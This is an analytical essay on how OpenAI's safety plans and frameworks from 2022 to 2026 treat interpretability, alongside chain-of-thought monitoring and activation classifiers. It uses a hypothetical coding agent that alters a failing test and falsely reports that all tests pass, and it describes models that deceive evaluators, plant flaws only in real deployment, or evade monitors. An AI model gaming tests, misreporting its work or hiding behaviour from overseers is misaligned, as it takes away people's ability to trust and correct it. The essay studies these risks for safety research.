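# How OpenAI's safety statements describe interpretability, 2024–2026

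## What interpretability is, and three roles a safety plan can give it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies why a model produced a given output. Some methods examine the computations inside the model, and others use the reasoning text that certain models write before they answer. Developers want these methods because a model that behaves well in a test may have learned either the task or what testers reward, and the outputs can look the same.

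*Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's plan for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, listed interpretability as one way to check that a model is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the plan in May 2024 but has kept publishing safety documents, which describe interpretability in quite different terms. The significance of a mention depends on which method OpenAI meant and how much of the safety argument relies on it.

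### Weights, activations and the limits of reading code

A large language model consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, billions of them in a current model. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two units of the network. To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, passes the results to the next layer of units and repeats. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The numbers that the program computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input even though the weights are fixed after training. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 that receives the inputs 4 and 1 computes 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 0 (leaving out one simple further step). If the second input drops to 0, the same weights give 2.

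An engineer could learn almost nothing about what a model will do by reading the code that runs it. The same code could run a model that writes careful software or one that writes malware, depending on the weights, which nobody wrote. During training, a computer feeds the network text, measures how wrong each prediction is, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's researchers say they design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result.

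Those mechanisms can be odd. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network used Fourier transforms, a tool from the mathematics of waves, and researchers worked that out only afterwards.

OpenAI has every weight and activation of its models on its own machines, but it is hard to work out what these numbers mean. Researchers first hoped that each unit would represent one thing, but found that single units respond to several unrelated things. Weights are even harder to work with when activations aren't available. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares this to reading a program without being able to run it. Most interpretability methods depend on running the network and recording what happens inside.

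### Three methods and one faked test

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a model's computations. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. In its history of the term, *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes an early definition that compares the work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

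Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read it without any of the above.

To build an activation classifier, researchers choose a kind of behaviour in advance, collect activations from runs with and without it, and train a small detector to tell the two sets apart. Unlike reverse engineering, this doesn't require working out what the individual parts of the network do.

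A hypothetical example shows how much these methods differ. A company asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a function that calculates shipping charges. After the fix, 39 of the project's 40 tests pass. The agent then changes the expected value in the failing test to match its own wrong answer and reports that all 40 pass.

An engineer could find the edit by comparing the old and new test files, without using interpretability. But the comparison would not show why the agent made the edit, which could be legitimate if the original test was wrong.

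The agent might write in its chain of thought that the rounding case still fails and that changing the expected value is quicker than finding the bug. That would be plain evidence of intent, and easy to obtain. But the agent might instead describe the test as outdated, a respectable reason that had no influence on the edit, and a reader could not detect the mismatch from the text alone. The agent might also write very little. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) documents training runs on coding tasks in which the written reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which leaves a monitor little evidence.

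A classifier could still work on an agent that wrote nothing. Its score might jump when the agent typed the new expected value, and the company could stop the session and look. A high score would show only that the activations resembled those from earlier cheating. Sharkey and colleagues caution that such detectors pick up variables that correlate with the behaviour but may not cause it. If most cheating in the training examples involved edits to test files, the classifier might flag honest corrections to test files and miss an agent that cheated in a new way.

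Reverse engineering is the only one of the three that could fully answer the engineer's question. Researchers would trace how the network represents the failing test, which parts turn that representation into an edit, and whether anything along the path corresponds to the test being wrong. They could then disable those parts and check whether the faking stops. With a correct account, they could also predict whether the same agent would doctor a failed security audit, even though no one had tested that situation. Sharkey and colleagues use "understanding" a network to mean being able to make this kind of prediction. Nobody can yet do this for behaviour this complex in a model this large. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to carry out a particular behaviour. One of the clearest circuits OpenAI has published determines whether a Python string should close with a single or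 double quotation mark, in a model far smaller than its commercial ones.

### The roles and their tests

Suppose the same company now wants to let its agent change live software without an engineer approving each change. The company has to argue that this is safe, and interpretability could play several roles in that argument.

A developer might argue that its researchers searched the model's internals for any mechanism of deceit and found none. That argument depends entirely on the search. Interpretability is then a core pillar, meaning a method without which the plan's central argument fails.

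Or the company might rely on restricted permissions and automatic rollback, and separately pay a laboratory to map the agent's circuits, hoping for a complete account some years from now. The company could close the laboratory tomorrow without having to withdraw any claim about the agent. The mapping is therefore a research bet, meaning work that might bring a large benefit but that no current safety claim depends on.

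A classifier that flags suspicious sessions is a supporting tool when it is added to those same permissions and rollbacks. It is in use and adds detection, but the safety case relies mainly on other methods. Without the classifier, the company would still have an argument for safety, but the argument would be weaker and the company would catch fewer fakes.

The tests work best in a fixed order. The first is whether the argument fails without the method. If it does, the method is a core pillar, even if nobody has built it yet, because a plan for the future can depend entirely on something that does not exist. If the argument survives, the next tests are whether any current safety claim depends on the method and whether the method is in use. If both answers are no and someone is researching the method, that suggests it is a research bet. A document can also praise interpretability in passing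 without giving it any role.

A method is "in use" only if a company applies it to models that it trains or deploys. A demonstration in a paper does not qualify. Chain-of-thought reading met this standard by March 2026 at the latest, when *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviewed the reasoning and tool use of OpenAI's own coding agents across its standard internal deployments.

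A company's own terms do not settle which role interpretability has in its safety plan. In 2023 OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but the argument for a bet can still depend on one of the methods it includes.

The test for a core pillar is harder to apply to layered safety plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, chosen so that the company depends less on any one of them. The fact that other layers would remain without a method does not seem enough to make it a supporting tool, since that is true of every layer. The better question is whether OpenAI could make the same claim, for the same stage, without the method. The post says that during training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it depends more heavily on sandboxing (sealing the model off from outside systems) and on monitoring. It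 is hard to see OpenAI making the same claim about that stage with no monitoring at all, so monitoring as a whole comes close to a core pillar, while one detector within it may not.

### A hard case: activation classifiers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company uses activation classifiers as the first stage of its monitoring and passes whatever they flag to automated investigators. The post doesn't use the word "interpretability". It describes the classifiers under the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring", although they examine activations rather than the text of the chain of thought.

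Whether such a classifier counts as interpretability depends on the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations that are causal and falsifiable, and a classifier's score is not an explanation. *Mechanistic?* reports that many recent authors apply even the narrower term, mechanistic interpretability, to any inspection of a model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues include detectors trained on activations in their review, with the reservation about correlation. If interpretability means methods for understanding why a model produced an output, a classifier provides at most a first clue, though it comes from the same research and also uses the model's internals.

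The classifiers are a supporting tool under either definition. They are already in use, so they are more than a research bet, but OpenAI's central argument about monitoring does not depend on them, because some of its most important traffic skips them. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an account of a post that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, traffic from its most advanced training runs and from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, goes straight to a reviewing model. A search of OpenAI's documents for the word "interpretability" would miss the classifiers, which is a good reason to sort the documents by method rather than vocabulary.

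### What each kind of document commits OpenAI to

A plan sets out what a company intends to research. It can pledge money or computing power but seldom commits the company to a method. In 2023, for example, OpenAI wrote that it expected its priorities to "evolve substantially". A statement of principle commits a company to even less, because it explains an outlook and normally contains no threshold or deadline that an outsider could check. Research announcements report a result and usually express a hope about it.

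Preparedness frameworks are firmer. OpenAI's is its policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) tied capability levels to "specific operational commitments". Under the framework, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level, and at "Critical" it must also do so during development. In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development, as the framework requires. However, OpenAI can change the framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2025), and its leadership may reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees it.

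OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis mentions an exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

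OpenAI publishes safety reports on individual models, called system cards, that describe what it tested and what it found. A mention of interpretability in a system card is therefore a claim of fact, whereas in a plan it would be a statement of intent. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that developers can meet the act's reporting duties through system cards.

OpenAI's 2026 posts about its safeguards don't fit neatly into any of these kinds. They describe present practice and announce internal requirements, some of which OpenAI has yet to write into its Preparedness Framework. They may still carry legal risk. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general alleges the company's safety promises are deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it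 out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

The main documents, in order of date:

- August 2022: OpenAI's plan for alignment research
- July 2023: the Superalignment plan
- December 2023: the first Preparedness Framework
- June 2024: a research announcement on finding concepts inside GPT-4
- March 2025: a statement of principle on safety and alignment
- April 2025: the updated Preparedness Framework
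- November 2025: the research announcement on sparse circuits
- May 2026: the Frontier Governance Framework, with a short notice by OpenAI (2026) on how it relates to the Preparedness Framework
- August 2026: the post on pacing model development
- September 2026: guidelines on training and on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), the subject of The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*
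- October 2026: the post on monitoring for misaligned behaviour
- November 2026: the post on managing risk from training to deployment

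## Interpretability in OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023 both aimed to have AI systems do most alignment research. The 2022 plan mentioned interpretability as a gap, while the Superalignment plan of July 2023 made it one of two ways to check that a model was aligned.

### Three pillars and an admission

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment, and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. The plan concentrated on the training signal, the judgements of good and bad output that a model learns from, and had three parts, which they called pillars.

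One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people prefer when they compare several. OpenAI had used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. This took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training, and people preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger without this training.

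RLHF works only if people can tell good work from bad. Few people could find every flaw in a large codebase, and a model trained on their mistaken judgments may learn to give the answers people want to hear. OpenAI therefore also wanted to train models to help people evaluate other models' work, an approach it later called scalable oversight. In one early test, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critical comments.

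The remaining pillar was to have AI systems do alignment research while people reviewed the results. OpenAI expected this to work because it believed evaluating research is much easier than producing it.

"Our approach to alignment research", OpenAI's 2022 plan, does not include interpretability among its three pillars. Its list of limitations says that the plan "underemphasizes the importance of robustness and interpretability research" and that OpenAI was "currently underinvested" in both. (Robustness here means good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs.) It also invites people with the right background to apply for jobs. OpenAI had once had a prominent interpretability group, but its leader, Chris Olah, had left to co-found Anthropic, and most of the work had stopped.

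Interpretability was not a core pillar of OpenAI's 2022 plan in the sense used here, because the plan's argument would be the same without it. No safety claim depended on it, and OpenAI was not using it to check its products. Some interpretability research began that year, so it counts as a research bet, but a small one that the plan hardly mentions.

This weakness mattered because, as OpenAI conceded in the same list, the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal. In that case, a model could receive excellent feedback and still turn out misaligned, and the 2022 plan offered little help in detecting this.

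### Superalignment as an argument

In its 2023 plan, OpenAI wrote that RLHF would not scale to AI systems much smarter than people, because it relies on human supervision and people would not be able to supervise such systems reliably. OpenAI had no way to align such a system directly, so it proposed to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

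The scheme works only if people can trust the first automated researcher. A researcher with hidden goals could recommend flawed techniques, and people might adopt them. OpenAI planned to establish this trust in three stages, which it described as training, validation and a stress test of the whole pipeline.

For training, OpenAI named scalable oversight and generalization. Generalization is the question of how a model that learned from cases people can check will behave in cases they can't. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Leike gave the example of a model that learns to write code from human reviews. It might learn to avoid all bugs or only the bugs that people find, and either would be consistent with the reviews. To study the problem on a small scale, his team labeled questions in a dataset as easy if a small model answered them correctly, trained on only the easy questions,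 and measured how well the training carried over to the hard ones.

Validation consisted of two automated searches. One looked for problematic behaviour. The other looked for "problematic internals", and OpenAI called this automated interpretability.

For the stress test, OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its techniques could detect them. The misbehaviour could be harmless. For example, Leike suggested a model that tries to run a particular do-nothing Python function without its overseers noticing. Researchers could then use interpretability tools to compare the misaligned model with a normally trained one.

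### Why behaviour might not be enough

Leike described his team's job as distinguishing a system that wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are watching. He told 80,000 Hours that this was difficult because "both of these systems look exactly the same when we're looking."

More testing does not necessarily reveal harmful behaviour. A coding model might plant a security hole only when it finds signs that a real company is using it. OpenAI could give such a model a million test tasks and never see the security hole, because none of the tasks would meet the condition. A tester who guessed the condition could fake it, but a capable model might recognise the fake. In a footnote to the 2023 plan, OpenAI listed models' inability to "detect and undermine supervision during training" among the assumptions that could break down.

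Training can make this worse. Leike pointed out that human feedback on code teaches a model which kinds of bug reviewers catch and which they miss. If the model had a reason to hide something, it would know where reviewers were unlikely to find it.

Leike divided alignment methods into those that train a model and those that validate the result, and said developers must keep the two separate, for the same reason that a teacher doesn't hand out exam questions in advance. Interpretability, his leading candidate for validation, was meant to supply evidence not already shaped by training. After using scalable oversight to align a model, researchers would look inside it for signs of deception or of plans to copy its own weights out of the company's control.

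Leike said that if they found such signs, they should not simply train the signs away, because training against the tools would probably make the tools useless. The model could keep the behaviour and lose only the signs. The blogger thezvi similarly warned in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that punishing the behaviour one detects causes deception.

A search that found nothing would be harder to interpret. Leike counted it as evidence only if the researchers knew their tools could find deception where it existed. The stress test therefore also serves as a check on the tools, since without planted cases nobody would know how often they miss deception. A tool that misses deception OpenAI planted offers little reassurance about deception that arose by accident.

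### Whether the plan needed interpretability

Leike was less committed to interpretability than the published plan might suggest. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, recorded in the weeks after the announcement, he called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He saw a good chance of solving alignment "purely behaviorally", and he had no good account of how even a complete understanding of a model's internals would let people align a superintelligence.

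Leike had more searching methods in mind than ordinary tests, which seem unable to distinguish two systems that behave identically under observation. One of these methods measures what he called the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers take a piece of code and have a model introduce a subtle flaw. They train one copy of a model, the discriminator, to tell the flawed version from the original, and ask another copy to write a critique of the code. If the discriminator identified the flawed version 95% of the time but the critiques mentioned the flaw only 60% of the time, the model would have information about flaws that it wasn't reporting, and a gap that large would be a warning. A small gap would suggest that if a similar model had planted a flaw, the critic would point it out.

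Leike expected this to work because training a discriminator can adjust all of a model's weights at once, so it can draw on information stored anywhere in the network without anyone locating it first. He illustrated this with an admittedly unrealistic case in which a single unit records whether the code is bad. If each example rules out half of the remaining units, the number of examples needed to find that unit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of units, or about 18 for a network of 300,000.

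Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that the discriminator might learn to spot things that look like flaws to people, and that the whole process could settle on criticism that sounds good. Leike agreed that this was an important concern. He proposed measuring it, for instance by training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight flagged it. As with any test of this kind, a model deliberately trained to deceive may differ from one that becomes deceptive unintentionally.

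He also thought generalization could serve some of the same purposes as interpretability. If researchers could train a model to answer easy questions truthfully and its honesty carried over to harder ones, they could ask it directly whether another model's code contained a hidden flaw. His team had not yet shown that this worked.

Leike still supported interpretability research. Researchers can record and change every activation in an artificial network, which no one can do with a human brain, and he thought it would be "crazy" not to use that. But he said that interpretability had yet to produce a "slam dunk" result on language models. His example of such a result was discovering something new about a GPT-4-scale reward model, the network that stands in for human raters during RLHF. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said it was plausible that OpenAI could align its automated researcher "with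 no interpretability at all".

Leike estimated an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from 60% a year earlier. He gave AXRP five reasons for his optimism, and in them he mentioned interpretability only as one example of a field where researchers can measure their progress.

Leike seems to have wanted interpretability mainly to improve the measurement of alignment. He described a hypothetical company with a model that would earn a billion dollars a week. The model is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried. The company delays release while the experts look again, but their results are inconclusive, and each further week of delay is harder to defend. Leike proposed using a broad set of techniques to get very good at measuring alignment before that happened.

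Judging by the published text alone, interpretability is nearly a core pillar of the plan. OpenAI named two ways to validate its automated researcher, interpretability and a search for bad behaviour, and the search could fail in exactly the case that OpenAI was most concerned about. Leike's interviews suggest that interpretability was less central, since he named substitutes for it and thought the plan might succeed without looking inside the model. He co-wrote the plan and co-led the team, so his reading deserves considerable weight.

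Validation is best understood as the core of the plan, and interpretability as a speculative line of research within it. Without a way to check its automated researcher, OpenAI could not hand over the work, and its argument would fail. If it lacked only interpretability, it would have to rely on substitutes that were also unproven. In 2023 OpenAI did not base any safety claim about its existing products on automated interpretability, which it had demonstrated only on an old model.

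### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Leike told 80,000 Hours that signs of deception could be anywhere in a model, so a useful method has to examine fine detail and also cover the whole network. People studying a network by hand could examine the detail but could not cover the whole network. OpenAI researchers tried to do both by using GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, to study GPT-2, a much smaller and older one. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented this work in May 2023, two months before the Superalignment plan.

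They worked on neurons, the individual units of the network. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps:

- **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages of text, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
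- **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron would activate at each token.
- **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The more closely the two rise and fall together, the higher the score.

As a hypothetical example of the scoring, suppose a neuron's activations on the four words "from Paris to Toronto" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. If GPT-4 described the neuron as responding to names of cities, the simulated activations might be 0, 10, 0 and 10, which have a correlation of about 0.58 with the real ones. A description such as "places in Canada" might produce 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation would then be 1, despite the difference between 8 and 10, because correlation ignores scale. The researchers did find a neuron that activated on Canada-related text.

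OpenAI ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. The method worked less well on larger models, which was a problem for a plan aimed at systems far larger than GPT-2.

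The researchers had some success in raising the scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its explanation, using a more capable model as the explainer, and changing the design of the network under study. Leike was most attracted by the automatic score, which lets a team try a change, see whether the score rises, and put more computing power into whatever works. OpenAI presented the project as part of automating alignment research, the third pillar of its 2022 plan. Wu, one of that plan's three authors, led the project with William Saunders, according to the contributions statement in the technical paper of the same name by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023).

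OpenAI itself described more basic limits of the method. No short description fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and some neurons may respond to concepts people have no word for. The explanations covered only what text a neuron responds to, not what the neuron then does. A neuron that activates on full stops might help capitalize the next word or count sentences, and its explanation would be the same in either case. Because the explanations describe correlations, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

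In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), researchers outside OpenAI used two tests to check how serious this was. The first checked whether a neuron activated on all the text that matched its explanation and on no other text. The second intervened on the neuron to see whether it played a causal part in how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

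Oikarinen's *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also raised doubts about this way of scoring. It tested common scoring methods by drastically altering the labels marking where a concept occurs. A sound score should change in response, but many didn't. Oikarinen recommends plain correlation, but not when it is calculated on a mix of random text and the text that activates a neuron most strongly. The finding matters for the count of 1,000 because OpenAI described a score of 0.8 as covering most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which leaves the weaker activations in doubt.

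OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that it wanted to eventually interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment, but that it had "a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal something like dishonesty. Leike said that running the method on GPT-4 was possible in principle but would be very expensive, and not worth it with explanations of this quality. When OpenAI promised in its Superalignment plan to automate the search for problematic internals, the best available prototype could describe a few neurons in an old model but could not determine what they did.

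### The end of the Superalignment team

The team's first research paper, in December 2023, was about how to supervise AI models (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, 2023). Five months later both of its leaders left. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, went first, and Leike followed within hours (Hetzner, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, 2024). Leike at first posted only "I resigned" (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). On 17 May he gave his reasons in a long thread on X, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by urging his former colleagues to change the company's culture and telling them "I am counting on you" (Goldman, Fortune, 2024).

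News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its other research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier. Google and Meta had made similar changes, and all three companies argued that safety work is better spread throughout an organisation than kept in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions.

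In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never received anything close to that. According to Quartz's summary of the same reporting, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused the team leaders' requests for more processors. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

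It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the pledge was loosely worded. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due a little over 4% by the time it closed. Leike had also said in his 80,000 Hours interview that the computing power was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team".

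According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. That would fall well short of an even schedule, though it would fit the loosest reading, under which most of the computing power was still to come. The reported refusals are more damaging than the percentages, because Leike had said in 2023 that he was confident of getting more than 20% if the team had a good plan for using it, and by Kahn's account the team could not get what it asked for in the first year.

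Kahn also reported that OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Schulman took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to a Wired report relayed in Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). Interpretability research continued at least for a time. On 6 June, three weeks after the dissolution, OpenAI published *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024), which used a different method to search for concepts in a much larger model.

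Many of the people who had worked on these projects left. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Schulman, Wu and Steven Bills, the first author of the neuron paper, among the safety researchers who had left, along with Collin Burns, who had led the work on generalization. By December, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) were calling the group behind the neuron paper the "departed but not forgotten" OpenAI Interpretability team in their university class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. When OpenAI set out its safety principles in March 2025, all four people it had credited with writing the 2022 and 2023 plans had left the company.

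## Interpretability in OpenAI's general safety principles and preparedness documents

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principle from March 2025, does not use the word "interpretability". The first Preparedness Framework of 2023 and the Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 do not use it either. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, uses it only in an appendix of example safeguards, which lists interpretability as a way to control a model's behaviour. The Superalignment plan had instead proposed using it to check whether a model was aligned.

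### Learning from deployment

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI says it has changed its view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. A company with that view can only practice for the moment, and OpenAI gives its initial decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it wants to use what it learns from deploying each one to make the next one safe.

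This affects what evidence OpenAI needs. Under the Superalignment plan, it had to know whether an automated researcher was trustworthy before handing over any work, and good behaviour alone could not show this. A company that expects gradual progress can release a model, see what goes wrong and correct the next one. But it mostly learns about behaviour this way, which is less help against a model that behaves well because people are watching. OpenAI showed some awareness of this problem when it wrote that it was cautious about assuming "alignment by default" and named a model deceiving its operator as a problem to tackle early. However, it suggested testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities, which still relies on observing their behaviour.

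OpenAI organised the statement around five principles, and named many methods under them:

- Embracing uncertainty: evaluations throughout training and deployment, tests in secure settings, and gradual release.
- Defense in depth: training models to hold safety values, follow instructions and resist hostile inputs, combined with monitoring, information security and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).
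- Methods that scale: AI-written critiques of other models' work, moderation by GPT-4, and using the reasoning of o1, an early chain-of-thought model, to improve its own alignment.
- Human control: published rules for model behaviour, scalable oversight, models that ask their supervisors about unclear risks, containment and fail-safes.
- Community effort: publishing and funding safety research, supporting government expertise and making voluntary commitments.

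OpenAI comes closest to describing interpretability in its discussion of human control, where it says it creates "transparent, auditable, and steerable models" by building explicit policies into training. Its main example is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. An auditor could use the document to check whether a model's answers follow a published rule, but the audit would not show what in the model caused it to break one.

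In the other phrase, OpenAI promises interfaces that let people "visualize, verify, guide, and audit AI actions" during development and after release. For the coding agent that faked its test results, such an interface might show every file the agent edited and every command it ran. It could in principle also show the agent's internal features, but OpenAI mentioned only actions.

Both phrases also assume that people will do the auditing. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi doubts that they will. He expects companies to take people out of the loop once those people stop contributing, because competition rewards companies that give AI more autonomy. His objection applies to human oversight in general, and it would cover interpretability too unless computers did most of the inspecting, as the 2023 plan intended.

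Interpretability would fit better under the principle of defense in depth than under either phrase. OpenAI wants layers of defense arranged so that an incident would occur only if all of them failed, and it wrote that each has "unique strengths and gaps". The layers help more when their gaps differ. Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one in a thousand gets past all three. But if a model disguises one in twenty well enough to fool every layer, at least one in twenty gets through, fifty times as many. A detector that reads the model's activations might catch some of the actions that look innocent from outside. OpenAI did not make this argument, and its statement gives interpretability no role.

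In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described five layers of safety: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. These range from a model's values to the security of the system around it. Interpretability was not one of the layers, but this shows little about how OpenAI regards it, because the layers are mostly properties that OpenAI wants and interpretability is a method for finding out whether a model has them. Pachocki also discussed chain-of-thought faithfulness, the aim of keeping a model's written reasoning true to the process that produces its answer.

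### "Dependable evidence" in the beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out five months after the Superalignment plan. It tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical on each risk, before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

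The evaluations in the sample scorecard of the Preparedness Framework (Beta) all measure behaviour. One tests whether a model can exploit flaws in how a test rewards it, and another tests whether it can breach the security around its own weights. The sample safeguards include refusals, restricting access to trusted users and removing material from the training data, none of which requires examining a model's internals.

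But at the critical level, the beta adds a requirement that such tests might not meet. OpenAI wrote that it would need "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. This concerns what a model would do on its own initiative, possibly in situations nobody has tested. The evidence could come from examining the model's internals or from a very large set of behavioural tests, and OpenAI did not specify which.

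Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, objected to this gap in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that OpenAI would eventually have to explain in more detail what evidence would be enough. He also argued that once a scheming model (one that hides its real aims) could cause a catastrophe, companies should use control evaluations unless they had a better plan. These evaluations test whether safeguards would hold even if the model were hostile.

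In December 2023 OpenAI could leave the question open because its Superalignment team was working on it. The beta framework lists Superalignment among the teams that would recommend safeguards, and it links to the Superalignment announcement where it mentions alignment research. When OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, the framework was still in its first version and did not specify the evidence.

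### Version 2 and its five claims

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Version 2 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and keeps only two thresholds, High and Critical. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Version 2 drops the sentence about dependable evidence. It instead separates harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model acting on its own, and offers five claims that OpenAI could make about the second kind of harm. An appendix pairs each claim with example safeguards and ways to assess them.

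| Claim | Example safeguards | Evidence suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability: the model cannot carry out the harm by itself | None, because this is a question of capability | Tests show that it cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires |
| Value alignment: it applies human values in new situations, without instructions | Generalization from trained values; steering or interpretability to control deception and scheming | Red-teamers try to provoke harmful acts; reports, monitoring and manual inspection of past deployments show no significant failures |
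| Instruction alignment: it follows instructions, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out the harm | Training on instructions and on detailed behaviour rules; training to estimate uncertainty | Large-scale use or realistic tests show that it consistently does what users intend |
| Reliable and robust system oversight: people and AI monitors detect and prevent harm | AI monitors, human approval, readable and faithful reasoning, logs that nobody can edit | Red-teamers build or imitate a hostile agent and measure how much the monitors catch; studies test whether people act on warnings in time |
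| System architecture: the model lacks the access it would need | Limits on internet access, credentials, files and memory | Red-teamers attack the restrictions, and the model tries to break weaker versions of them |

OpenAI has to show only that one or more of the five claims deals with every plausible known route to severe harm. It could therefore argue that a model is safe because it has no internet access or useful credentials, without claiming anything about the model's values. The framework's argument would still hold if interpretability were removed from the appendix, so interpretability is not a core part of version 2.

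In Version 2, OpenAI starts from "known" routes to harm, those it has already identified, and looks for safeguards against each. In 2023, part of the appeal of searching a model's internals was that it might reveal a problem nobody had thought to test for.

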